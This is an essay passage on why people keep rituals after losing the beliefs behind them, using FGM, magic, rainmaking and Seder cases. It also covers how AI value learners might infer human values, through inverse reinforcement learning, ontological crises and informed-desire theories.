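Egypt's health warnings also had some effect on whether families cut their daughters at all. From 1994 to 2003, the health ministry sponsored radio broadcasts about the medical consequences. Some villages received the signal better than others, so the effect of the broadcasts can be separated from that of national laws. Women whom the campaign had reached as girls were 13% less likely to have been cut. The bride price paid by their grooms' families was also 25% lower. Their parents had apparently been right that cutting was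 valuable in the marriage market, where it served as a sign of chastity. Correcting beliefs about health could not remove that incentive, which is the one that matters in village C.

Organisers asked people at meetings in Somalia to step into a circle on the ground if they favoured giving up infibulation. Cutting declined where participants had already expected many others to agree, but where they had expected few to agree, fewer people stepped into the circle and cutting did not decline. The outcome depended on what people believed about their neighbours, as the trust in village C does.

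Efforts to change beliefs behind practices other than genital cutting have had equally mixed results. The Nigerian television drama *Shuga* made viewers more accepting of people with HIV and more likely to get tested. It also clearly explained the benefits of condoms, but did not increase their use. In India, an employer showed videos about the advantages of teaching jobs to the families of female teachers, but the families' attitudes did not change, possibly because they suspected the employer's motives.

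### Rites that declined with their theory

The English gave up many magical practices. In *Religion and the Decline of Magic* (1971), the historian Keith Thomas described how people in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries paid "cunning" men and women to find stolen goods, cure illnesses and identify witches. By the early eighteenth century, most educated people no longer took these services seriously. In 1736, Parliament stopped treating witchcraft as a crime and began punishing people who pretended to have magical powers.

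Thomas found that magic lost credibility in England before people had anything effective to replace it. A doctor in 1700 could cure little more than a doctor in 1600. If Malinowski was right about why people use magic, the better tools should have come first. Thomas attributed much of the decline to a new picture of nature as a machine and to growing confidence that people could solve their own problems in time.

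This is good evidence that people value the goal. Clients paid a cunning man for a result, and those who stopped believing he could deliver it stopped paying, just as village A stops its ceremony whether or not anyone digs a well. But belief changed unevenly, and village healers still had clients in the nineteenth century. Some educated people may also have dropped magic mainly because it had become embarrassing.

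Rainmaking in China is harder to interpret because the state suppressed it. Imperial officials led prayers for rain as part of their duties until the last dynasty fell in 1912. Later governments campaigned against "superstition", and some villagers resisted. During the drought of 1934, farmers in Yuyao, in eastern China, killed a headmaster and party official who had tried to stop their rain procession. The writer Lu Xun discussed the killing in an essay that year. After 1949, the Communist government suppressed public rites while also building reservoirs and providing weather forecasts.

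Official rain prayers have disappeared, which fits the goal view, but the bans alone could explain most of that. Some local worship returned when the state relaxed its controls. In *Miraculous Response* (2006), the anthropologist Adam Yuet Chau described a revived temple in northern Shaanxi to the Black Dragon King, a rain god. Visitors still wanted results from him, but they now asked for help with illness, business and family troubles as well as for rain.

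### Rites that outlived belief

Other rites have survived among people who do not believe the doctrine behind them. In a Pew Research Center survey of Israel published in 2016, 87% of Jews who called themselves secular had attended a Seder, the ritual meal of Passover, the year before. About 40% of secular Jews said they did not believe in God. Even if every secular Jew who stayed away was an unbeliever, about two-thirds of the unbelievers must have attended.

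People at a Seder retell how God freed the Israelites from Egypt, and they can value telling that story with their family without thinking it is true. This supports the view that people value the practice itself. It also fits village C, because a person who skips the family Seder may seem to be turning away from the family. In the United States, however, Pew found in 2020 that Jews who described themselves as having no religion attended Seders much less often than other Jews, so a practice can survive the loss of belief but become less common.

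In Japan, a 2008 survey by the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* found that about 73% of people made a New Year visit to a shrine or temple, although about 72% said they did not believe in any religion. At least 45% therefore made the visit while saying they had no religious belief. But the Japanese word for religion suggests an organised faith with a creed, and someone who rejects that may still half expect a god to help with an exam. Some visitors probably don't believe the visit has any effect, like people who knock on wood without believing in it.

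Church ceremonies in the Nordic countries are similar. In a 2010 Eurobarometer poll, 28% of Danes said they believed there was a God. About 80% of Danes then belonged to the national church, and roughly seven in ten teenagers went through confirmation, in which they publicly affirm the Christian faith. The sociologist Phil Zuckerman interviewed Danes and Swedes for *Society without God* (2008), and many told him they married in church or baptised their children because it was traditional. A confirmed teenager also gets a party and presents, which MacIntyre would call external goods.

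In all three places, belief faded over generations while families continued to gather, so few of these people ever had to decide what to do after suddenly learning that a doctrine was false. Their rites also served a different purpose from a cunning man's services. People went to a cunning man for a specific result, such as recovering stolen goods, while a Seder marks a point in the year. Practices that people use to get a specific result may be more likely to end with the belief than practices that mark the year or the stages of a life. This pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on a handful of cases.

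### Facts that change moral judgements

Factual messages can also affect how strongly people condemn a practice. *Tweaking the Moral Temperature* describes two studies of 757 and 637 American adults. Americans generally regard male circumcision as a matter of custom or preference, and female circumcision as a moral issue. Some participants read factual messages about the harm male circumcision can do and its negative effects on sexual functioning. These messages predicted stronger moral opposition to it, because readers felt more negative emotion and were more inclined to see the practice as harmful and as a violation of autonomy.

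Other participants read that female circumcision lacked such harms, and this predicted weaker moral opposition. These messages leave out a lot, including the injuries that infibulation causes. Participants' moral judgements followed what they had just read, whether or not it described the practice fairly.

These results support the goal view's claim that people's attitudes depend on beliefs about consequences. They seem to conflict with the experiment by Stein and colleagues, in which Jewish participants agreed that a hospital circumcision would be safer but were still angrier at the proposal to require it. However, those participants were defending their own ceremony, while the Americans who read about female circumcision were mostly judging other people's. The messages also changed only the opinions participants gave in a survey, and no one checked whether they affected later decisions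 about circumcising a son.

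## Whether a value learner can tell these motives apart

People who keep a practice after losing the belief behind it may love the practice, want their neighbours' trust or just feel uneasy about stopping. A value learner that only watches them has to work out which of these motives they have. Computer scientists and economists have found limits on how much a person's behaviour can reveal about what they want.

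### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary planning, a program is given a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the actions that produce the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method, in which Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. The method suits route choice well because travellers usually know roughly where a road leads.

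Most of these programs assume that people choose noisily, usually but not always taking the better option. In the standard version, the logarithm of the odds that someone picks one action over another equals the difference in value between the two, measured in units of the noise. Suppose a village holds its rain ceremony in 95 years out of 100. The odds are 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is about 3, so the learner estimates the ceremony's net value at about 3. It then adds back the burden of 3 and infers that the villagers expect a total benefit of about 6.

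A value learner can't tell why the ceremony is worth 6 to the villagers. If rain is worth 20 to them, they may think the ceremony raises the chance of rain by 0.3 and place no value on the ceremony itself. They may also think it raises the chance by 0.1 and value the ceremony itself at 4, or know that it has no effect on rain and value it at 6. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports the same trade-off in its statistical model, where a change in the estimated utilities can be offset by a change in the estimated beliefs, with almost no effect on the predicted choices.

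Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that even "model-free" methods, which don't represent beliefs explicitly, rely on this assumption. With a rain ceremony, a learner that made this assumption would credit the whole 6 to the rite itself and mistake village A for village B.

A learner that knows what people want can sometimes work out what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Taking that goal as known allowed the researchers to infer what servers believed about where to aim, and they concluded that some of those beliefs were distorted.

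Watching people when conditions change also helps. If a drought doubles the value of rain to 40, villagers who want only rain should put up with a burden of 12 instead of 6, while those who value only the rite should still stop at 6. This would separate the two groups, provided that the drought doesn't make people value the rite more.

### Three explanations that always fit

Inferring what people want also requires an assumption about how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including their biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the actions and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is consistent with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

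Some of these splits are very simple. For example, a village might farm all year and hold a ceremonial dance every spring. One split pairs a fully rational planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the villagers actually do at each moment and 0 for anything else. This split implies that the villagers have never made a mistake and that they value everything they do, including stumbling in the dance.

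A second planner is anti-rational and always picks the worst action. The reward function then gives −1 for whatever the villagers do and 0 for everything else. On this reading, the villagers hate farming and the ceremony, and a helpful AI system would stop both.

The third planner is indifferent. It produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is, so the reward can be 0 for everything. Villagers with this reward want nothing, so a learner has no reason to help them.

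All three splits predict the villagers' behaviour perfectly. Watching them for longer does not help, because the proof assumes that the learner knows what they would do in every situation, including after a lecture on the weather. If they would give up the ceremony after the lecture, the interpretation that treats them as rational is that they value the ceremony until they hear the lecture, and then value free time instead.

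Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any correct split can reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of the three splits adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so each is about as simple as a split can be.

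The true split is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly where people go wrong. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true split is longer but leave this as a conjecture. They do show that there is another split of about the same length, in which people want the opposite of what they really want and are systematically bad at getting it. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the villagers love rain or hate it.

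Nobody thinks that farmers are trying to starve, because people rule out that reading using assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. An AI system will have them only if someone builds them in or gives it a way to learn them from people.

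Less absurd splits are harder to rule out. Suppose a villager gives up the ceremony after an AI system explains the weather to her. She may have wanted rain and learned that the ceremony doesn't bring it, or she may have loved the ceremony until the system embarrassed her into giving it up. Her behaviour fits both accounts, and choosing between them requires an assumption about what separates informing someone from manipulating them.

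Looking inside a person's reasoning might help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls instead of folding in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, think from his confident manner that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. Someone who could read the procedure she followed would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but they would first have to know which parts of the procedure represented each.

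### Learning goals and mistakes together

Evans and colleagues built normative assumptions into their program that infers why someone took a detour to a café. It assumes that people usually do what seems best to them but may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In one test, a character ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café, apparently to avoid walking past the doughnuts. The program gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, whereas a simple count of his visits would suggest that he preferred doughnuts.

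Of 50 volunteers who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought he preferred the café. This is evidence that the program interprets people much as other people do, but not that either is right. The program and the volunteers were also both close to evenly divided. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard than human judgement.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to have a program learn people's biases from data. They simulated characters that moved around small grids looking for rewards. Some characters were short-sighted or easily tempted, and others misjudged the odds that a step would go wrong. A neural network had to learn how each kind of character planned and what it wanted. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward an agent could earn by pursuing the goals the network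 had inferred.

| What the program assumed or learned | Share of the available reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned biases from examples with known goals | 90% |
| Learned biases, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learned biases with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the program had help. The program in the last row, which had none, learned almost nothing about what the characters wanted but was the best at predicting what they would do on new grids. For a perfectly rational character, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the program that started from near-rationality. Accurate predictions of what villagers will do are therefore poor evidence that a value learner knows what they want.

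Marklund and Van Roy had more success by letting people compare outcomes. They simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around, as in the treasure example, so the two often disagreed about which of two short routes was better. After about 15,000 comparisons from each person, a program recovered nearly the same goal from both.

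The program learned faster when both routes in a comparison ended in the same place, because the person then expected the same thing to happen next in both cases, and those expectations cancelled out. A village won't answer 15,000 questions, but a learner can use the same idea by asking people to compare futures in which they get the same amount of water.

### Newer programs

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the planner and train a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with the goal behind it. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. The method works only if new behaviour is of the same kind as the examples. Using it on ceremonies would therefore require examples from villages whose values were already known, and working out those values is the original problem.

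Other researchers use language models. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that lists possible combinations of goal and belief. For each combination, a language model can estimate how likely a person with that goal and belief would be to take the action just observed. The program adds up this evidence step by step and selects the combination that fits best. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also combines language models with inverse planning.

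Language models are trained on many descriptions of why people do things, so they probably encode many of the normative assumptions that people share, and they may encode prejudices too. A model trained mostly on texts that treat ritual as superstition may favour village A's motive over village B's before it receives any evidence. Selecting the best combination also hides ties, and a value learner needs to detect a tie between village A and village B.

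Some economists are more optimistic about recovering beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) analyses people who decide how closely to examine their options before choosing. In the simplest version of the model, an analyst who has worked out people's preferences can also recover their prior beliefs from their decisions, even if those beliefs are false. But an analyst who doesn't already know the beliefs can recover only some features of the preferences. The result also depends on people choosing the way the model describes.

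A robot can reduce the ambiguity by asking about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first watches a person demonstrate a task without guidance. It then asks the person to demonstrate again while paying attention to the features that were left unclear, and it treats the new demonstrations as better evidence about those features. A value learner could do something similar with a ceremony by asking about situations that villagers rarely face.

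### Questions for the four villages

The learner could start by asking, "Would you hold the ceremony if irrigation guaranteed all the water you need?" A believer can answer this more easily than "Would you hold it if it didn't bring rain?", because she doesn't have to imagine that her ancestors are powerless. The question also makes her belief about rain irrelevant, much as routes with the same ending did for the robot. Villages A and D would say no. Village B would say yes, and so would village C, as long as neighbours still took attendance as a sign of commitment.

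To separate B from C, the learner has to ask whether people would take part if they had irrigation and nobody would see them. If it asked only about secrecy, all four villages would say yes, because they still expect the ceremony to bring rain, which is worth more to them than the burden.

The value learner could ask people to imagine that everyone wears a mask, so nobody can tell who has come. With water guaranteed, people in village B would still go, while people in village C would stay at home. The value learner should avoid asking people to imagine dancing alone, because company may be part of what village B loves.

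Yes-or-no answers can mislead if people have several motives. A fifth village might expect 6 from the rain, gain 2 in trust and value the rite itself at 2. With a burden of 3, its people would say yes to the ceremony with irrigation and no to the masked version. Village C gives the same answers, so a learner could miss that people in the fifth village also value the rite. A better question is how heavy the burden could become before they stopped taking part.

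| Heaviest burden people would accept | A | B | C | D | Mixed village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 6 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| Water guaranteed | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Water guaranteed and everyone masked | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The drop from the first row to the second is what people expect to gain from rain. The drop from the second to the third is what they gain in trust, and whatever is left is the value of the rite itself. This subtraction assumes that the motives simply add together. It would fail if, for example, people enjoyed the rite only because they thought it was bringing rain.

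The learner could also ask whether an easier rite would do, but it must specify who would get the easier rite. Suppose water is guaranteed and a committed woman in village C could secretly reduce her burden from 3 to 1. Her neighbours would trust her as before, so her net value would rise from 2 to 4. But if the burden fell to 1 for everybody, attendance would earn no more trust than the easy pledge did, and she would lose 1 by going. She should therefore want the easier rite for herself but not for the whole village.

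A man in village B might accept or refuse the easier rite, but he would give the same answer in both cases, because he loves the rite for reasons that do not depend on what it proves to his neighbours.

Some people will give village B's answers without loving the rite. A villager who fears a god's anger, or who feels uneasy about skipping the ceremony, would also attend in a mask even if her fields were already watered. The learner could ask whether she would be glad to lose that feeling, or whether she hopes her children will have it. Someone else may say she would still attend because she has seen canals run dry and doesn't believe the water is guaranteed. She still wants rain, so the learner should check that she has accepted the premise.

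### Why village D needs a different kind of study

Villages A and D have the same numbers in every row of the table, and asking more questions about the ceremony would not tell them apart. The learner has to look for village D's unnoticed benefit by comparing planting dates, pests and harvests with and without the ceremony.

The benefit may be hard to see even there. Suppose the common planting date adds 5 to the harvest, but luck typically moves the harvest up or down by 10 each year. The learner would need more than 60 village harvests with the ceremony and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A village that holds its ceremony every year has no harvests without it to compare, so its people understandably missed the benefit.

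Preferences become useful again once the learner has found the ceremony's effect on the harvest. If it described two seasons to the people of village D, one with the ceremony and a good harvest and one with neither, they would choose the first. But the learner would not know to mention the harvest until it had done the research.

### How far to trust the answers

What people say they would do often differs from what they do, a gap that economists call hypothetical bias. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap using an American survey of older people. In 2016, the survey asked some respondents under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. In 2018, it recorded their health and whether they were working.

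According to people's answers, poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual choices showed a smaller effect, especially among those approaching retirement age. Most people can picture being too ill to work, but few villagers have seen a guaranteed water supply or a masked rain ceremony, so the villagers' answers will probably be less accurate.

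Méango and colleagues suggest using such answers to sort people into types instead of taking them as forecasts. One job-seeker may put his chance of taking a job at 90% whatever the pay, while another says 90% if the pay is high and 10% otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but the second clearly cares more about pay. Similarly, a villager whose answer falls from 90% to 10% when the learner mentions irrigation probably cares more about water than one who says 90% both times.

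This works only if the things that shape people's answers also shape their decisions. That condition fails if people are trying to please whoever is asking or to avoid condemnation. Some Somalis in Norway suspected that neighbours who spoke out against genital cutting did so to avoid condemnation.

The question about masks is especially easy to spoil. If the learner asks a woman in village C whether she would come masked, and her neighbours can hear, she can show her commitment just by saying yes. Everyone will then say yes, and village C will look like village B. The learner should ask in private and keep the answers secret, including from other AI systems that work for the neighbours.

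When irrigation reaches a few villages, the learner could then check some answers by comparing what people do with what they said they would do. If only 60 of the 100 people who said they would keep dancing are still dancing three years later, it should trust such answers less elsewhere. But it should not assume the same rate in other villages, because the first to get irrigation may be richer or less devout.

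## Values that depend on the false belief, and people who do not want to know

In each of the four villages, people wanted something that could exist without the false belief: rain, the rite itself, their neighbours' trust or a good harvest. Some values include nothing of this kind. Someone who values obeying God values it for its own sake, and a family that leaves food for its ancestors may simply want the ancestors to eat. If there is no God and the dead cannot eat, a value learner can't find a better way to achieve either aim.

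Suppose another village holds a yearly rite for its ancestors. The villagers think the rite makes the ancestors content. They value that contentment at 8 for its own sake and expect nothing in return. The rite's burden is 3, so its net value to them is 5. If they learn that the dead feel nothing, its net value falls to −3. The figure in village A was also −3, but the people there still wanted water and could dig a well.

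### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an ontological crisis as what happens when an agent adopts a new ontology and its old goal is no longer well defined. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states of the world meet its goal.

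De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model, O₀, to its new one, O₁. In the old model, a function U gives each state a value. The agent looks for a function φ that matches each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to several with a probability for each. The value of a new state is then the U of its matching old state, or the average U of several matches, weighted by their probabilities.

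To choose φ, de Blanc uses a second function that translates from the old model to the new one. If an agent translates a state in the new model into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should work in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations. His program searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

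He tested this with an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end to the same old end, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matched the new third position about half to the old second and half to the old third. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1, and every other position stayed at 0. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the same matching would have given the new fourth position a value of 1 and the new third about 0.5.

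Under De Blanc's method, strangely, the villagers should carry on with the ancestor rite as if they had learned nothing. Their old model has two states, "rite held, ancestors content" and "rite skipped, ancestors not content". The new model has only "rite held" and "rite skipped". Nobody ever sees the ancestors, so the two models predict the same observations after the same actions. De Blanc requires that a translation ignore how states are labelled and preserve the structure of models that match exactly, so his method values "rite held" at 8.

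In village A, by contrast, people can see whether it rains. A dry season in the new model translates into a dry season in the old one, and the old model gave dry seasons no value, so they stop the ceremony. The method preserves the ancestor rite only because the belief behind it made no testable predictions. That is hard to accept, since the villagers cared about the dead, not a label in a model. De Blanc offers the method as a first attempt and calls it ad hoc and impractical for large models.

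### Gods, apples and atoms

The cryptographer Wei Dai applied the idea to people in *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012). Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its goal refers to coins and the new model lists only particles.

In Wei Dai's view, people also have values that refer to a rough everyday model of the world, which contains oneself, other people and inert matter. None of these is a basic ingredient of physics. People avoid the robot's problem by keeping the everyday model and consulting physics only when they need it. Dai doubts that this will still work if people can one day copy or merge their minds, and he thinks there may be no principled way to translate human values into a new model.

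*Ontological crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of such a crisis. Wei Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of gods, oneself, other people and matter is much like a world without the gods, especially when either is compared with a world of particles.

One reader replied that it is harder to cope with learning that something is unreal than with learning that it isn't fundamental. Someone who learns that apples consist of atoms can go on valuing apples as certain arrangements of atoms, but nothing in the villagers' new model corresponds to a contented ancestor. Wei Dai may be right that their model of the world changes little, but it no longer includes the ancestors their rite was for.

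Another reader imagined someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure above every other concern. If she stopped believing in God, the concerns she used to ignore would determine what she does. Wei Dai doubted that anyone has such priorities, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. He added that such a person would go on acting as if God existed, because she could never reduce the probability to exactly zero. Likewise, a villager who put her ancestors above everything else would still hold the rite even if factual correction left her thinking there was only a one-in-a-million chance that they existed.

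### Whether values survive a loss of faith

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that some values are hard to keep once people understand them deeply, just as it is hard to value faith in God after you stop believing in God. Thane Ruthenis replied that new beliefs do not damage people's real values. Believers may value faith itself, and so will refuse to give it up. They may have valued something that came with it, such as a sense of purpose, which they can now pursue directly. Or they may have wanted an accurate picture of the world and thought that God was part of it.

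Ruthenis compared the believer to a boy who looks forward to a cake his mother has promised to bake. When he gets home, he learns she was too busy to bake it. He still values cake as much as before, but there is less of it in the world than he thought, and he might bake one himself.

Others in the discussion objected to comparing God to a cake. A missing cake doesn't make anything else less valuable, but many believers think that other things are good because God wills them. A devout person may be unable to imagine herself without faith, and may refuse to recognise a future unbeliever as her successor. On this view, losing faith ends one agent and starts another in the same body, much as a country can get a new government.

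Ruthenis answered that religions encourage people to think this way, and that a former believer may later deny that any such death took place. Something must also guide people as they rebuild their lives, and he thinks their real values do.

Ruthenis's account allows more than one outcome for the ancestor rite. If the villagers wanted only contented ancestors, they still want them but can never have them, so they stop the rite and think the world is worse than they had supposed. If they wanted to honour the dead, they can continue, because the people they honour once existed even if their spirits do not. A woman who promised her dying grandmother that she would hold the rite each year can still keep that promise, although the rite doesn't feed her grandmother.

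If losing faith creates a new agent, the villagers' later choices are poor evidence of what they used to value. A learner could not infer from their stopping the rite that they had only ever wanted their ancestors to be content, or from their continuing it that they had loved the rite itself all along.

Rites such as the Passover Seder survive among unbelievers, but belief usually faded over generations, so their survival does not show that a believer who lost the belief would still value the rite. One participant made a similar point about the belief in immortal human souls, arguing that medieval people died and were replaced by people with a different idea of what a human being is, without ever being persuaded to value human beings without souls.

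Ruthenis's account is more plausible for most villagers, who also love their children, their friends and their songs, and will probably go on loving them. But it risks becoming true by definition, because he suggested that "values" might mean whatever survives a change of ontology. A learner that adopted this definition could find out what people valued only by correcting their beliefs and seeing what was left. The two accounts also nearly agree about someone who values only obedience to God, since Ruthenis accepts that she might find the world worthless and break down.

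Some people may be able to keep the value without the belief. A third participant argued that a god's absence from the physical world is no reason to stop caring about the god, because people can still consult an imagined one. A reader of Wei Dai's post similarly proposed replacing "do what God wants" with "do what God would want, if God existed". Villagers could likewise do what their grandmother would have wanted. This preserves obedience to her better than care for her, because offering food can't relieve her hunger if she is only imagined.

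### An informed self who cannot exist, or who is a stranger

A value learner might try to avoid these questions by asking what the villagers would want if they knew everything relevant. Brandt and Railton defined a person's good in roughly this way, which puts what the person would want if informed ahead of what they actually want.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. An informed self would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside. If she lived them one after another, her memories of earlier lives would change how she experienced later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which someone who remembers many kisses can no longer experience. Likewise, a villager who remembers knowing, in an earlier life, that the dead can't hear could not experience the rite as a believer does. If she instead forgot each life before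 starting the next, she would end up with a believer's verdict and a sceptic's verdict and no obvious way to combine them.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects in *Against utilitarianism* that this argument demands too much, because it requires a judge who never makes mistakes, a standard no moral theory could meet. A judge who is merely well informed can have gaps in her knowledge and sometimes contradict herself. This reply works well for many everyday choices, but it is less helpful when a belief transforms the experience, as it may for people who feel their ancestors' presence.

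The philosopher Connie Rosati objected that a person's informed self may be too unlike her for its advice to matter to her. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends their faults. Her informed self would need an empathy that she lacks to understand how they feel. But then she might care no more about its advice than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. Rosati also doubted that one personality could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity. Anyone adaptable enough to do so might have no character of her own on which to base a choice between them.

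Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He also suggests requiring the informed self to know just what the actual person is capable of knowing, which would keep the two more alike. Rosati also complains that these accounts tie people to their current motives and leave no room for questions about what kind of person to become. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers that people's ideals can count among their motives. A villager who wants to become braver about unwelcome facts may therefore have a reason to listen to an informed self who has lost her faith, while a neighbour whose ideal is unquestioning devotion may not.

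Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a person whose informed self converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require. The informed self then wants her to convert too, and she reasonably refuses. Shemmer concludes that an informed self's advice should count only if the informed self could justify it to the actual person, or to someone she has good reason to trust.

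If a villager's only aim in leaving out food was to feed the dead, the informed self could, by this test, tell her to stop because the dead do not eat it. It could not tell her to give up the rite just because it had tried life without the rite and liked it better. But Shemmer thinks the test also excludes things that people ordinarily consider good for them. For example, it would not let an informed self recommend vanilla ice cream to someone who had tasted only chocolate, unless the recommendation served a goal she already had.

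### Why not use the desires people already have?

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should improve those desires first. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. People keep a watch working so that it tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined what time it was, there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is good for them, there seems to be no independent truth for better-informed desires to track.

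Sobel replies that a desire based on a mistake is, in a sense, not for the thing as it really is. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart when the two of them would be miserable together. She wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Accurate information would make her desire more truly a desire for its object, and this reason for informing her doesn't presuppose that the marriage is bad for her. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel still thinks informed-desire accounts are the most plausible available, despite his own earlier objection to them.

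Sobel's reply explains why a learner should be wary of the villagers' desire to hold the rite. They want a rite that comforts the dead, and no such rite exists. The reply is less helpful with their desire that the ancestors be content. The villagers can learn from information about the world that this will never happen, but not that contented ancestors would be less wonderful than they imagined. Once informed, they may still want this while knowing that they cannot have it.

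### The same facts in two orders

Even if improved desires have authority, there are many ways to improve them. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that these ways may lead to different values, and that nothing clearly makes one of them correct. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. Its readers think they have seen the truth, but their friends think the book has brainwashed them. It is unclear whether an idealised self should have read the novel.

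Carlsmith also worries about the order in which people learn things, which could matter for a rite too. Suppose two sisters in the ancestor village each learn that the dead cannot hear and that the rite's old songs describe how the village's founders lived. At first, neither values the rite for its own sake.

The older sister learns about the songs first. She still believes in the ancestors, so she goes to the rite for several more years, listens closely and comes to value the singing at 5. When she learns that the dead cannot hear, the rite's net value to her is 5 − 3 = 2, so she keeps going.

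The younger sister learns about the dead first. The rite's net value to her falls to −3, so she stops going. When she later reads about the songs, they interest her, but hearing them would be worth only 2 to her. Going would have a net value of 2 − 3 = −1, so she stays at home.

The sisters now know the same facts and assign the same probabilities to everything. Under Bayes' theorem, the order of the evidence doesn't affect their final beliefs, but it does affect what they do in the meantime, which shapes what they come to love. A learner could ask the younger sister to attend a few times so that she has the same experience, but she would be listening to the songs knowing they were addressed to nobody, and she might never come to love them as her sister does.

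A learner therefore needs a rule for choosing the order, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each possible source. The facts do not determine which order is best. People's present opinions about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Asking what they would choose after ideal reflection is circular, and a process can too easily produce people who approve of it, just as someone brainwashed into egoism may well recommend brainwashing.

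The best reply is that the disagreement may be limited. Carlsmith allows that different methods might converge, and that even if they don't, most might agree on a good deal. Similarly, people can tell who is bald without an exact definition. In the example, both sisters would attend if the burden were below 2 and neither would if it were above 5, so they disagree only between those figures. A learner that tried several orders could be fairly confident of any verdict that was the same in all of them.

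Carlsmith concludes that people cannot leave the whole question to a hypothetical self, and that at some point they have to decide which of their possible selves to listen to. The older sister may be right to trust the self who loved the songs, but no fact about the songs requires her younger sister to do the same.

### A believer who would rather not find out

All these methods assume that learning more helps a person. Stuart Armstrong describes a believer who wants to keep believing forever. She avoids certain sceptical arguments, but is sure that her god would protect her from doubt if she ever looked into them. She says no when asked whether she wants to doubt her god, but yes when asked whether she wants to learn the truth, because she expects the truth to confirm her faith.

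Both answers make sense from her point of view. Suppose learning the truth is worth 1 to her and losing her faith would be a loss of 50. If she is 99% sure that an inquiry would support her faith, she expects it to be worth 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so she agrees to it. If the inquiry is in fact certain to destroy her faith, an AI system with that information should put its value to her at 1 − 50 = −49. This calculation replaces her false probability with the true one but keeps her values, and it implies that she would not want the system to correct her belief.

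The result can change if her fear of doubt also rests on a false belief. Suppose 45 of the 50 units come from her belief that doubters are punished after death. Without that belief, she would lose only 5 units by losing her faith, and the inquiry would be worth −4, so she would still rather not know. If all 50 came from that belief, the inquiry would be worth 1, and she would want the truth. A learner that corrects only some of her false beliefs in its model of her can therefore get the wrong answer.

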